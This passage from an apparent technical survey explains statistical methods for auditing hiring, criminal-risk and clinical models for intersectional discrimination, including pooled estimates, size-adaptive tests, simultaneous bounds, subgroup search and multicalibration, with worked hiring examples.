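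Suppose the tool selected 24 of the 80 white men in the small audit, 26 of the 80 white women and 8 of the 24 Black men. The scatter is then 0.27, but luck alone would produce about 0.63, so τ² is zero. Every group gets the same estimate, 30.5%, so the impact ratio for Black women is 1.0. The problem shrinks as the sample grows.

| Applicants | Black women | Observed rate | Weight on their own data | Pooled estimate |
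|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 19% | 0 | 30.5% |
| 2,000 | 160 | 18% | 0.57 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 18% | 0.89 | 19% |

Another method in the comparison, the James–Stein estimator, shrinks every group's distance from the average by the same proportion. It would estimate the rate for the 16 Black women at about 28%.

Pooling is attractive because an observed rate for 16 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points. But the pooled estimate of 30.5% is more than 12 points above the true rate of 18%. Pooling reduces the average error across all groups, but it can increase the error for the one group that the tool treats differently.

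### Structured regression

Empirical Bayes treats all groups as equally related. Herlihy and colleagues propose structured regression, which borrows more information from groups that share a characteristic.

1. Calculate each group's observed rate.
2. Describe each group by a list of features. These include a term for each characteristic (Black, woman), a term for the exact combination (Black woman) and, where available, averages of relevant facts such as years of experience.
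3. Fit a regression that predicts the rates from the features, giving larger groups more weight and penalizing large coefficients.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on nine tenths of the data, checking it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth.

In symbols, the regression chooses coefficients θ to minimize

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{\sigma^2}\,(\text{prediction}_g - Z_g)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

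The combination terms reproduce the observed rates exactly when there is no penalty (λ = 0), while a very large penalty gives every group the same estimate.

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that refers diabetes patients for extra care after they leave hospital. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Combining race, sex and age gave 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients in a sample. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and James–Stein were all much more accurate than the observed rates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. These intervals require a special bootstrap procedure, because the estimates are deliberately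 biased and ordinary intervals around them would be too narrow.

Those are averages over many groups, and an auditor looking for intersectional discrimination cares most about the exceptions. In the hiring example, the terms for race and sex draw on data from Black men and white women, so together they predict the additive rate of 36% for Black women instead of 18%. Only the separate term for Black women can lower the estimate, and the penalty shrinks or removes that term unless the data strongly support it. Drawing on the other groups would help if the discrimination were additive, because the rates for Black men and white women would then be a good guide to the rate for Black women.

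Testing directly for an interaction can help. The auditor fits one model with race and sex alone and another that adds their combination, then checks whether the second fits better than chance would explain. With 200 applicants, the interaction effect is 17 points but its standard error is about 16, so the auditor cannot distinguish it from chance. With 10,000, the standard error is a little over 2 points, and the auditor can clearly detect the interaction.

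The test can also indicate an interaction where none exists. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. When they treated every clip as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and sex. When they averaged the clips for each speaker, they found evidence only for separate effects of race and sex. The second analysis is sounder because forty clips of one person provide little evidence about anyone else. The same problem arises in an employer's records if some people apply for many jobs. In another experiment, Herlihy and colleagues generated artificial scores that depended only on each patient's number of diagnoses. The test still indicated a strong interaction between age and race, even though the model already included the number of diagnoses.

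A pooled estimate is useful for ranking many groups or deciding where to collect more data. A report on one employer should show it next to the observed rate, because a reader who saw only 30.5% would not know that the tool had selected 3 of 16.

### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara and colleagues use the observed rates without adjustment and change the test to suit the size of the group. The auditor counts the people selected and rejected within the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, which divides the gap between the two selection rates by its standard error. A result more than 1.96 from zero counts as a violation. If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian calculation instead.

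For the full hiring example, the counts are 144 and 656 for Black women and 2,888 and 6,312 for everyone else, so the Wald test applies. Black women's rate is 13.4 percentage points lower than everyone else's, with a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.2 points.

The Wald test is unreliable in small groups because it estimates random variation from the observed rate. If a system rejects everyone in a tiny group, the observed acceptance rate is zero, and so is its estimated variance. For a group of two girls under 18 in Ferrara and colleagues' US census data, the Wald interval ran from 20.4 to 19.2 points below everyone else, which is far too precise for two people. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave the same interval. Their Bayesian method gave a range from 19 points below to 49 points above.

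In the audit of 200 applicants, the counts are 3 and 13 for Black women and 58 and 126 for everyone else. The count of 3 is low enough to call for the Bayesian method. This method adds one to each count to represent having little prior information, which gives 4, 14, 59 and 127. These four numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible set of true shares for the four categories. The auditor draws thousands of sets from this distribution, calculates the gap in selection rates for each, and keeps the middle 95% of the results.

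For the 16 Black women, that range runs from about 27 points below everyone else's rate to about 13 points above it. The range includes zero, so the result is not a significant violation. The same calculation gives a probability of about 83% that the tool's true rate for Black women is lower than for everyone else, which is well short of proof but more informative than the test result alone.

Adding one to each count amounts to a starting guess that the tool selects half of every group, but most hiring tools select far fewer. Adding one raises Black women's estimated rate from 19% to 22% and shrinks the estimated gap from 12.8 points to 9.5. The starting guess matters a great deal for the smallest groups. When Ferrara and colleagues based it on earlier data, the upper end of the range for the two girls fell from 49 points above everyone else to about 1 point above. For the 1,522 Black people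 in the same data, every starting guess gave nearly the same range.

They compared the test with a fixed rule that flags any gap of more than 10 points, using the census data and COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They split each dataset into training and test portions in 20 random ways. For one small group of defendants, the fixed rule's result changed in roughly half of the splits, while the size-adaptive test's result was the same in all of them. In a large group, the test found a significant gap of less than 10 points, which the fixed rule missed. No cutoff on the size-weighted gap from Kearns and colleagues could reproduce the test's results. The exact minimum count at which the method switches matters little, since the number of violations in the census data was almost constant for any value between 10 and 1,000.

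These results show that the test is more stable than a fixed rule, but not that it is right more often, because nobody knows which groups in the two datasets faced a disparity. The test also checks only whether a gap differs from zero, so in a large enough group it would count a gap of half a point as a violation, although few courts would care about a gap that small. The published procedure applies the same 5% threshold to each group, no matter how many groups the auditor tests.

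### Bounds that hold for every group at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) addresses both of these problems. Its method lets the auditor ignore gaps below a chosen tolerance, and its guarantees cover a whole collection of groups, including overlapping ones such as women and Black women.

They distinguish between certifying a group, which means stating with a guarantee that its disparity lies within some bound, and flagging it, which means reporting that its disparity exceeds the tolerance. They consider a false certificate the more serious mistake, so they keep the probability of issuing even one below a limit such as 5%. For flags, they limit only the expected share that are false.

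The method for certifying uses the bootstrap.

1. Calculate each group's gap, which is its rate minus a target such as the overall rate.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all. Recalculate every gap and note how far it moved.
3. Rescale each movement to allow for the size of the group, and keep only the largest.
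4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and find the value *t* that the largest movement exceeds in only 5% of the repeats.
5. Convert *t* into a margin of error for each group.

Because *t* comes from the largest movement in any group, the margins hold for all the groups together. For a group that makes up a share α of the data, the version that Cherian and Candès recommend gives

$$\text{margin} = t\,\sigma\,\frac{\max(\alpha,\, p_*)^{3/2}}{\alpha^2},$$

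where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across everyone and *p*\* is a minimum share, which they set at 1%. For groups above the minimum, the margin grows in the usual way, so halving the group's size increases it by about 41%. Below the minimum, halving the group's size makes the margin four times as large. The method technically covers very small groups, but its bounds on them soon become too wide to be useful.

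By a rough calculation for the four groups in the hiring example, the margin for Black women would be about 3 points with 10,000 applicants. Their rate is 12.3 points below the overall rate, so the auditor could state that it is at least 9 points below. With 200 applicants, the margin would be about 22 points, and the auditor could not tell whether Black women's rate was above or below the overall rate.

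The guarantee holds only if the people in the audit are an independent random sample from the population of interest and the developer did not train the model on them. The outcome must have a limited range, as yes-or-no decisions do. The collection of groups may be infinite but not arbitrarily complex, which rules out defining a group as whoever turned out to be misclassified. The guarantee becomes exact only as the sample grows, although *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes these tests as valid in finite samples. In simulations by Cherian and Candès, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time with 100 to 400 records, and 88% to 91% of the time with 1,600.

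The auditor uses the bootstrap to calculate a p-value for each group, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to decide which groups to flag. Cherian and Candès prove that this limits the expected share of false flags in large samples if the outcome is yes-or-no or the groups don't overlap, provided the target is known in advance and no group is vanishingly small. They expect it to work more widely. In tests on census data, the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit.

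Cherian and Candès also applied the method to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, looking for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. A false positive here is someone the score labels high-risk who does not reoffend within two years. Earlier work had found a high false positive rate for Black defendants. The audit showed that this was concentrated among young Black defendants, and it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. When they looked instead at how often a high-risk label proved correct, the method flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25. A flag therefore applies only to the measure and tolerance tested, not to other aspects of a group's treatment.

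An auditor who doesn't flag a group has not necessarily certified it. In the audit of 200 applicants, the data on Black women are too weak for the auditor to either flag or certify the group.

### Counting only the disparity beyond sampling noise

A list of flagged groups doesn't show how bad each disparity is. The significant-excess score, which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* introduces, gives each group a number instead. It is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval for the gap, or zero if the interval includes zero. If the interval runs from *l* to *u*,

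$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; l,\; -u).$$

The intervals come from the size-adaptive method of Ferrara and colleagues. For Black women in the full hiring example, the interval runs from 16.2 to 10.6 points below everyone else, so the excess is 10.6 points. In the audit of 200 applicants, the excess is zero.

The paper compares models by averaging the scores over all groups, which hides concentrated harm. In the full hiring example, the average excess is 3.2 points, even though the excess is zero for white men, about 1 point for white women and 1.3 points for Black men. Because the excess ignores direction, the average also counts the advantages of white women and Black men. Adding more groups without a significant gap would lower the average further. An auditor would do better to publish each group's score.

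A low score can mean that a model is fair or that there are too few records to detect disparities. In the paper's tests on 1,000 German loan records, a standard model had significant disparities in fewer than one of 31 groups on average. For COMPAS, which has about five times as many records, the figure was 27 of 35 groups. The German model may be fairer, but the smaller dataset could also explain its near-zero score.

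The paper warns that a real disparity in a small group can go uncertified. This matters especially when models are trained with the paper's method, which penalizes disparities that have enough statistical support and mostly ignores the others. A model could therefore go on treating a small group badly because the group is small. The paper suggests publishing the score with the observed gaps, intervals, group sizes and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. For groups too small to test, it recommends looking at other evidence, such as the features a system uses and the organization's documented practices. For the hiring tool, that would mean checking how it treats career gaps and job titles.

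As with subgroup fairness, an employer can get a better score by having less data. The excess for Black women falls from 10.6 points in the large audit to zero in the small one, although the tool is the same.

### Presuming the tool fair or unfair

Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who presumes that a tool is fair, and a pessimist, who presumes that it is unfair. An auditor who uses the size-adaptive test, flagging or the significant-excess score takes the optimist's position. Cherian and Candès take the pessimist's position when they certify a group.

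Himmelreich and colleagues define both tests by a minimum level *c* that the tool must reach for every group. Let *m* be a group's observed rate and *n* its size. The optimist declares the tool unfair only if, for at least one group,

$$m + 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} < c.$$

The pessimist declares it fair only if, for every group,

$$m - 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} > c.$$

Suppose an auditor sets *c* at 27.2%, which is four-fifths of Black men's 34% rate. For 3 of 16 Black women, *m* is 18.75% and the term after the plus or minus sign is 16 points.

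| Black women selected | Lower limit | Upper limit | Optimist's test | Pessimist's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 16 | 2.7% | 34.8% | Passes | Fails |
| 144 of 800 | 15.8% | 20.2% | Fails | Fails |

With 16 Black women, the tool's true rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 34.8%, so it passes the optimistic test, which uses the high end of that range, and fails the pessimistic test, which uses the low end. With 800, both tests give the same result.

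The pessimist's test is very hard to pass for small groups. The tool would pass only if it selected at least 8 of the 16 Black women, a far higher rate than for any other group. It would fail the optimist's test only if it selected 2 or fewer. If it selected 3 to 7, the verdict would depend entirely on which assumption the auditor started from.

The formulas have the same weakness as the Wald test. If the only member of a group is rejected, *m* is zero and so is the term after the plus sign. The upper limit is then zero, so the optimist would declare the tool unfair based on one person. An auditor can avoid this by using the ends of a Wilson interval as the limits.

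Increasing the number of groups affects the two tests differently. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, the test needs a correction for multiple testing. If the null hypothesis is that the tool falls short for at least one group, the test needs no correction, because a tool that falls short for a group can pass only if that group passes by chance. But every extra group makes it harder for a fair tool to pass this second test, and if even one group has only a handful of members, almost no tool could pass.

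In principle, an organization can do better on the optimist's test by collecting less data. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in 18 standard datasets by removing part of the data on the group closest to failing. The optimist's measure tended to improve as they restored the data, which suggests that the incentive may be harmless in practice. However, they retrained the model each time, so the extra data improved the model itself. An employer that buys a finished hiring tool and only audits it would not get this benefit from keeping more records.

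Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's test may suit uses where mistakes carry serious ethical risks. A court may have its own rules on the burden of proof. An auditor not bound by such rules can run both tests and call a group "unresolved" when their results conflict. "Unresolved" is the only one of the three possible findings that the data support for the 16 Black women.

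## Searching for the worst-treated group when there are too many to list

An auditor can test every group when there are only eight, as with race and sex in the hiring example, and a laptop can check even the 59,048 groups formed by ten yes-or-no characteristics. Longer lists soon become impractical to check. Němeček and colleagues used Californian census records in which 12 protected characteristics, some with many values, combine into about 56 million groups. With data like this, an auditor needs a way to find a badly treated group without checking every one.

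### Enough data, too many groups

The amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of groups. Kearns and colleagues note that with *d* characteristics and 2ᵈ groups, an auditor needs only about *d*/ε² people to estimate a figure for every group to within ε. This follows from a standard bound. With *m* people, the chance that the estimate for any given group is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Multiplying by 2ᵈ limits the chance that the estimate is off for even one group. To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs

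$$m \ge \frac{(d+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of one percentage point and a 5% risk of exceeding it, the required sample is about 53,000 people for ten characteristics and 88,000 for twenty. The sample grows by only two-thirds even though the number of groups grows about a thousandfold.

The estimated figure is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and are selected, which the size-weighted gap requires. Estimating the selection rate within each small group still requires the far larger samples calculated earlier.

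Computing time is a separate problem. Checking every full combination of twenty characteristics takes about a million calculations, and forty characteristics would take about a trillion. Kearns and colleagues asked whether a faster method could always avoid checking every combination.

### Auditing as a learning problem

They showed that finding a violated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in machine learning. A learning algorithm searches a class of rules for one that predicts a yes-or-no label. The learning is agnostic because no rule in the class has to fit the data perfectly, and weak because the algorithm only has to beat chance. If some rule in the class is wrong at most ½ − ε of the time, the algorithm must find one that is wrong at most ½ − ε′ of the time, where ε′ can be smaller than ε.

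In an audit, the label is the system's own decision, and the rules may use only protected characteristics. Each group defines a rule that predicts "selected" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else, or the reverse.

Suppose a system selects half of all applicants, and a group with share α has a selection rate of ½ + β. Its weighted gap γ is αβ. Since the overall rate is ½, the rate for everyone else must be ½ − αβ/(1 − α). The rule based on this group is therefore right with probability

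$$\alpha\left(\tfrac12+\beta\right) + (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12+\frac{\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\right) = \tfrac12 + 2\gamma.$$

So any violated group gives a rule that predicts the system's decisions better than chance, and an algorithm that can find such rules can find violated groups. By the same equation, if a rule predicts the system's decisions with accuracy ½ + γ, the people it predicts will be selected form a group with a weighted gap of γ/2, so an algorithm that can find violated groups can also solve the learning problem.

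In the extreme case from Kearns and colleagues, the classifier accepts only Black men and white women. Predicting that only men are accepted is correct half the time, and so is predicting that only Black people are accepted. Predicting that only Black men are accepted is correct 75% of the time. Black men are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points above average, so γ is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the formula also gives 75%.

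The hiring tool shows why the learning has to be weak. The tool rejects 70% of applicants, so the auditor should first give the selected and the rejected equal total weight. The disparity for Black women is severe, but they are a small group, so predicting rejection for them and selection for everyone else is then right only 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

### What worst-case hardness means

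Because the two problems are equivalent, a proof that one is hard applies to the other. Such proofs exist for two common ways of defining groups. A conjunction includes everyone who has all the characteristics on a list, such as being Black, a woman and disabled. A linear threshold gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person, and includes everyone whose total passes a cutoff.

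Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that even when some conjunction correctly predicts, say, 99% of the labels in a dataset, finding a linear threshold that predicts just 51% of them is NP-hard. No fast algorithm can do it on every such dataset unless P equals NP. Ghoshal and Saket (2019) showed in *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* that the problem stays hard if the algorithm may combine any fixed number of linear thresholds. A system could therefore, in principle, base nearly all its decisions on one combination of characteristics without a fast audit detecting it.

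These results rule out a fast method that works even on the worst possible data, so an auditor whose quick search finds nothing has not shown that the system is fair. Ordinary hiring or lending records may still be easy to search. Kearns and colleagues stress that the equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each dataset separately, so a standard learning method that predicts a system's decisions well on some dataset can also audit the system on that dataset.

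The hardness also doesn't affect groups defined by only a few characteristics, because an auditor can list them. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics give 9,920 groups that use three or fewer. The leading court cases on combined discrimination involved two or three grounds, so an auditor preparing for a similar claim is unlikely to face this problem.

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, asked whether the problem is easier when the characteristics follow a bell curve in every direction. For linear groups whose boundary passes through the center of the data, they found a method that gets as close to the worst violation as the auditor likes in a feasible time. For linear groups in general, they proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful result, or even reliably tell whether a violated group exists, provided that a problem used in cryptography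 is as hard as researchers assume. Race and sex don't follow bell curves, so neither result applies directly to a hiring audit, but the second shows that the difficulty isn't confined to strangely constructed data.

### The Learner and the Auditor

Kearns and colleagues also used the equivalence to train fairer classifiers. They set up a game between two algorithms, the Learner, which chooses classifiers, and the Auditor, which chooses groups. The Learner tries to minimize, and the Auditor to maximize,

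$$\text{error} + \sum_g \lambda_g\,(\text{weighted gap}_g - \gamma),$$

where γ is the tolerance and λ is the penalty that the Auditor attaches to each group, up to a fixed total. The version they tested works as follows.

1. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted gap under the average of all the classifiers so far. If the gap exceeds γ, the Auditor puts the whole penalty on that group.
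2. The Learner averages the penalties from all earlier rounds and trains the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties.
3. After thousands of rounds, the final system picks one of the Learner's classifiers at random for each decision.

Another version, which adds random noise to the Learner's choices, provably gets close to the best trade-off in a reasonable number of rounds. But both proofs assume that each player can solve its learning problem exactly, which is hard in the worst case. The experiment used ordinary linear regression in place of an exact solver.

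The Communities and Crime dataset described 1,994 US communities in the 1990s. The classifier used 122 features to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. The groups were defined by linear thresholds over 18 race-related characteristics, such as the percentage of residents from each racial group. The fairness measure was the false positive rate, the share of lower-crime communities that the classifier labeled high-crime.

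Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from a 21% error rate with no detected unfairness to a 12% error rate with a weighted gap of 0.025. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time. If the lower-crime communities in a group made up a quarter of the dataset, a weighted gap of 0.025 would mean a 10-point difference in false positive rates.

In 2018 this showed that the game could produce usable classifiers despite the hardness results. It was weaker evidence that the classifiers were fair, because Kearns and colleagues measured everything on their training data, and "no unfairness" meant only that the regression had found none. Their software, GerryFair, became the standard comparison for later search methods.

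### Three later search methods

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2026) presents Conditional Bias Scan, in which the auditor first names one protected group, such as Black defendants. The scan then searches for the subgroup whose results differ most from those of equivalent people outside the protected group. For example, it compares Black women with women who are not Black. This resembles the legal argument that a court testing for race discrimination should hold sex constant. An older method, from *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016), searches for any subgroup whose risk a model over- or underestimates, without making this comparison.

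The scan estimates what result each member of the protected group would have had outside it, using a model fitted to similar non-members. It then scores a subgroup *S* by

$$F(S) = \max_q \sum_{i \in S} \left[\, I_i \ln q - \ln(1 - \hat I_i + q\,\hat I_i) \,\right],$$

where *I* is 1 if the event happened to person *i* and 0 if not, *Î* is its expected probability, and *q* is the factor by which the subgroup's odds differ from those expected. If an auditor adapted this to selection rates in the hiring example and scanned for low rates among Black applicants, all Black applicants together would score about 5 and Black women about 40. The scan would therefore report Black women, with odds of selection 0.47 times those of white women.

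To avoid trying every subgroup, the scan adjusts its choice of values for one characteristic at a time. For a characteristic with *k* values, a mathematical shortcut finds the best set of values after checking fewer than 2*k* sets instead of nearly 2ᵏ. The scan repeats this from many random starting points, which usually produces a very good answer but doesn't guarantee the best one.

In a 2023 version of the paper, Boxer and colleagues tested the scan by planting biases in 100 partly artificial datasets based on the COMPAS reoffending data. The groups the scan found overlapped more with the planted ones than GerryFair's did. The comparison probably favored the scan, because the planted groups were of the kind it searches for. GerryFair did about as well on one of the two kinds of planted bias when the bias affected the whole protected group.

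On the real COMPAS scores, the scan singled out Black men. COMPAS had labeled 44% of Black men who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 19% of other men who did not reoffend. For Black defendants of both sexes, the rate was 42%, compared with 20% for other defendants, so restricting the comparison to men widened the gap only from 22 points to 25.

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare the makeup of two sets of people, such as the selected and the rejected. Their measure is the largest difference, over all conjunctions, between a group's shares of the two sets:

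$$\text{MSD} = \max_S \left|\,P(S \mid \text{selected}) - P(S \mid \text{rejected})\,\right|.$$

In the hiring example, Black women are 4.7% of the applicants selected and 9.4% of those rejected. This difference of 4.7 percentage points is the largest for any group.

They find this group with mixed-integer optimization, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, a variable is 1 if the group's definition includes a characteristic and 0 if it doesn't. The solver discards whole families of groups once it can show that none of them has a larger difference than the largest found so far. If it finishes, no group in the data has a larger difference than the one it returns. In tests on ten census datasets, some with more than five billion possible groups, it nearly always finished within ten minutes.

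The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of characteristics, but the guarantee is loose in an ordinary audit. With two characteristics and 3,032 selected applicants, the guaranteed margin is about 15 points, three times the difference in the hiring example.

In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues proved that this measure always identifies the same group as the size-weighted gap from Kearns and colleagues. The two are proportional:

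$$\text{difference in shares} = \frac{\text{weighted gap}}{P(\text{selected}) \times P(\text{rejected})}.$$

For Black women in the hiring example, that is 0.0099/0.211, or about 0.047. They also extended the search to linear groups and compared it with GerryFair on samples of 50,000 people from five census datasets. Even when limited to five minutes, the solver consistently found linear groups with notably larger gaps than GerryFair did. GerryFair could therefore classify a system as fair when it violates the fairness criterion for some group.

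| | Conditional Bias Scan | Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy | Mixed-integer optimization (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Parts of one protected group | Conjunctions | Conjunctions or linear groups |
| Returns | A subgroup, its score and a p-value | A conjunction and its difference in shares | A group and its weighted gap |
| Can prove that no group in the data scores higher | No | Yes, if the solver finishes | Yes, if the solver finishes |
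| Main test | Planted biases, COMPAS | Stability on ten census datasets | Gaps found on five census datasets, against GerryFair |

Hsu and colleagues doubt that auditors can rely on a solver's report that no violation exists, because commercial solvers gain speed from rounding and shortcuts that can cause errors. Such errors are a greater concern when an auditor wants to certify a system than when the solver finds a group, because anyone can then count the group's members and check its rate.

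The size-weighted gap gives small groups less weight, so the highest-scoring group may not be the worst treated. A search of the hiring data would rank white women, whom the tool slightly favors (weighted gap 0.007), above a group of 100 people, all of whom it rejected (0.003). An auditor concerned about small groups should search on an unweighted gap with a minimum group size, or use a score based on statistical evidence, as the scan does.

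### Confirming a group on fresh data

When a search picks the most extreme result from many, that result is usually extreme partly by chance. Suppose a fair tool gives all 10,000 applicants the same 30% chance of selection, and the applicants fall into 100 separate groups of 100. The lowest group selection rate will typically be about 19%, close to the rate for Black women in the hiring example. An ordinary 95% interval for that group would run from about 12% to 28% and seem to rule out the true rate of 30%.

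The simplest remedy is to divide the data at random before searching. The auditor searches one part for the worst-treated group, writes down that group's definition, and tests only that group on the other part. Luck in the first part has no effect on the second, so an ordinary test is valid without correction for the number of groups searched. In the fair-tool example, the group's rate in the second part would probably return to about 30%. The same person must not appear in both parts, which could happen if some people applied more than once.

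Němeček and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect when they trained classifiers to keep every group's gap within a set limit. The gaps met the limit almost exactly on the training data but slightly exceeded it on new data, mostly by less than half the limit.

Splitting the data is practical in the full hiring example, where each half would contain about 400 Black women, but with 200 applicants each half would contain only about eight. A permutation test avoids the split by using all the data to measure how extreme a result the search would produce by chance. Boxer and colleagues use the following procedure.

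1. Run the search and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle at random which people carry the protected characteristic, such as being Black, and leave the rest of the data alone.
3. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data and record its highest score.
4. Do this many times. The original result is significant at the 5% level if its score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Repeating the search on shuffled data corrects for searching because every shuffled search has the same opportunity to find a fluke. It also detects more real disparities than a Bonferroni correction would. But it is slow. A ten-minute search repeated a thousand times takes about a week, and the auditor needs a separate test for each protected group. Shuffling also breaks any real link between the protected characteristic and the others, such as a difference in age between Black and white applicants, so the 5%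 error rate may be only approximate.

A permutation test also doesn't correct the size of the gap. The disparity may be real but smaller than the search suggested, and a court deciding whether it is large enough to matter needs a figure that isn't inflated. If there is enough data to hold some out of the search, the auditor should report the gap measured on the held-out part. Otherwise, the auditor may be able to wait for the next round of applicants and test the same group on them, as long as the employer hasn't changed the tool.

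### Whether anyone could name the group

A confirmed disparity has limited legal use if nobody can say whom it affects. The groups in the Communities and Crime experiment were sets of places, defined by weighted sums of 18 figures. Applied to people, the same method could produce groups that are just as hard to describe. Suppose a linear rule gives two points for being a woman, two for being Black, one for being over forty and one for being disabled, and includes everyone with at least three points. The group contains all Black women, but also a disabled white woman of thirty and a Black man of fifty with no disability, two people who share none of the four characteristics.

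Neither could easily state in a complaint the ground on which they had suffered discrimination. A weighted total of three is not a protected characteristic, and it is unclear who the comparator would be. Even a law that allows any combination of grounds, such as California's, probably means characteristics that one person has together, not a score that different people can reach in different ways.

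Conjunctions are much easier to use than linear groups. A person can tell whether she belongs to a group such as "disabled Black women over forty", and each part of that description corresponds to a ground in a statute. Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions partly because a linear group can mix parts of several groups. Every conjunction can be written as a linear threshold, so an exact search over linear groups will always find a gap at least as large as the largest one among conjunctions. An auditor could use the linear search as a first screen, look for conjunctions within any group it finds, and test the best of these on fresh data.

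Conditional Bias Scan's subgroups can include several values of one characteristic, such as people under 25 or over 60, although the auditor can penalize complicated descriptions. They can also involve features that no law protects. In the COMPAS data, one scan flagged men aged 25 or over with up to five prior offenses because the score overestimated their risk compared with similar younger men. An unprotected feature does not necessarily rule out a claim, since the "plus" in the US Supreme Court case that began the sex-plus theory was having preschool children.

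An auditor preparing evidence for a legal claim can avoid most of these difficulties by searching only combinations of two or three protected characteristics. That list is usually short enough to check in full without a solver, and a claimant could name every group on it. However, the audit would miss a disparity that appears only when four or more characteristics combine.

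## Guarantees for risk scores across many overlapping groups

Many systems score people instead of accepting or rejecting them. A lender's model might put an applicant's chance of repaying a loan at 0.7, and a hospital's might put a patient's chance of readmission at 0.3. Calibration tests whether such scores are right, which parity metrics don't, but it too can hold for each race and each sex and still fail for Black women.

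Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen family, however much the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it along with a weaker requirement now known as multiaccuracy.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Multiaccuracy requires each group's average score to be close to its average outcome. Let *y* be 1 if a person turns out to have the predicted outcome and 0 if not, let *p*(*x*) be the person's score, and let *g*(*x*) be 1 for members of group *g* and 0 for everyone else. In the version used by Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, the error must stay within ε for every group in the family:

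$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,(y - p(x))\big]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The average covers the whole population, so the left side equals the group's share of the population multiplied by the gap between its average outcome and its average score.

Multicalibration makes the same comparison separately at each score *v*. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) adds up the gaps at all the scores and takes the worst group:

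$$\max_g \sum_v \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x)=v\}\,(v-y)\big]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The term in bold is 1 for people whose score is *v* and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose a new version of the hiring tool estimates each applicant's chance of doing well in the job as either 0.3 or 0.7. Half of the 800 Black women receive 0.3 and the other half receive 0.7.

| Score | Black women | Would do well | Actual rate |
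|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Average 0.5 | 800 | 400 | 50% |

The average score for Black women matches their average outcome, so their multiaccuracy error is zero. But the scores are 10 percentage points too low for those who score 0.3 and 10 points too high for those who score 0.7. Each set of 400 is 4% of the 10,000 applicants, so the multicalibration error is 0.04 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.008. An employer who interviewed only applicants who scored 0.7 would turn away 160 Black women who would have done well, rather than the 120 the scores predicted.

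The original definition, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, required the gap at each score to be small within each group, apart from a small fraction of the group's members, and did not weight the gap by size. It excluded groups below a minimum size. Under this definition, the error in this example is 10 points rather than 0.008.

### How the basic algorithm works

Their algorithm can start from any set of scores, such as 0.5 for everyone.

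1. Divide the scores into narrow bands.
2. For each group in the family and each band, compare the members' average score with their average outcome. Skip combinations with too few people.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that group and band, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no combination exceeds the tolerance, then give everyone in the same band the same score.

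The repetition is necessary because correcting the scores for one group can make them inaccurate for another. Suppose 400 white women also score 0.3 and 20% of them would do well. The average outcome across all women with that score is then 30%, so the score is accurate for women overall. Once the algorithm raises the Black women's scores to 0.4, only white women remain at 0.3, and that score is 10 points too high for them.

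It may seem that the corrections could go round in circles forever. They can't, because each one brings the scores closer to the truth overall. Let *p*\*ᵢ be person *i*'s true probability and *x*ᵢ their current score. If the algorithm adds the average gap δ to the scores of *n* people, the sum of squared distances from the truth falls by

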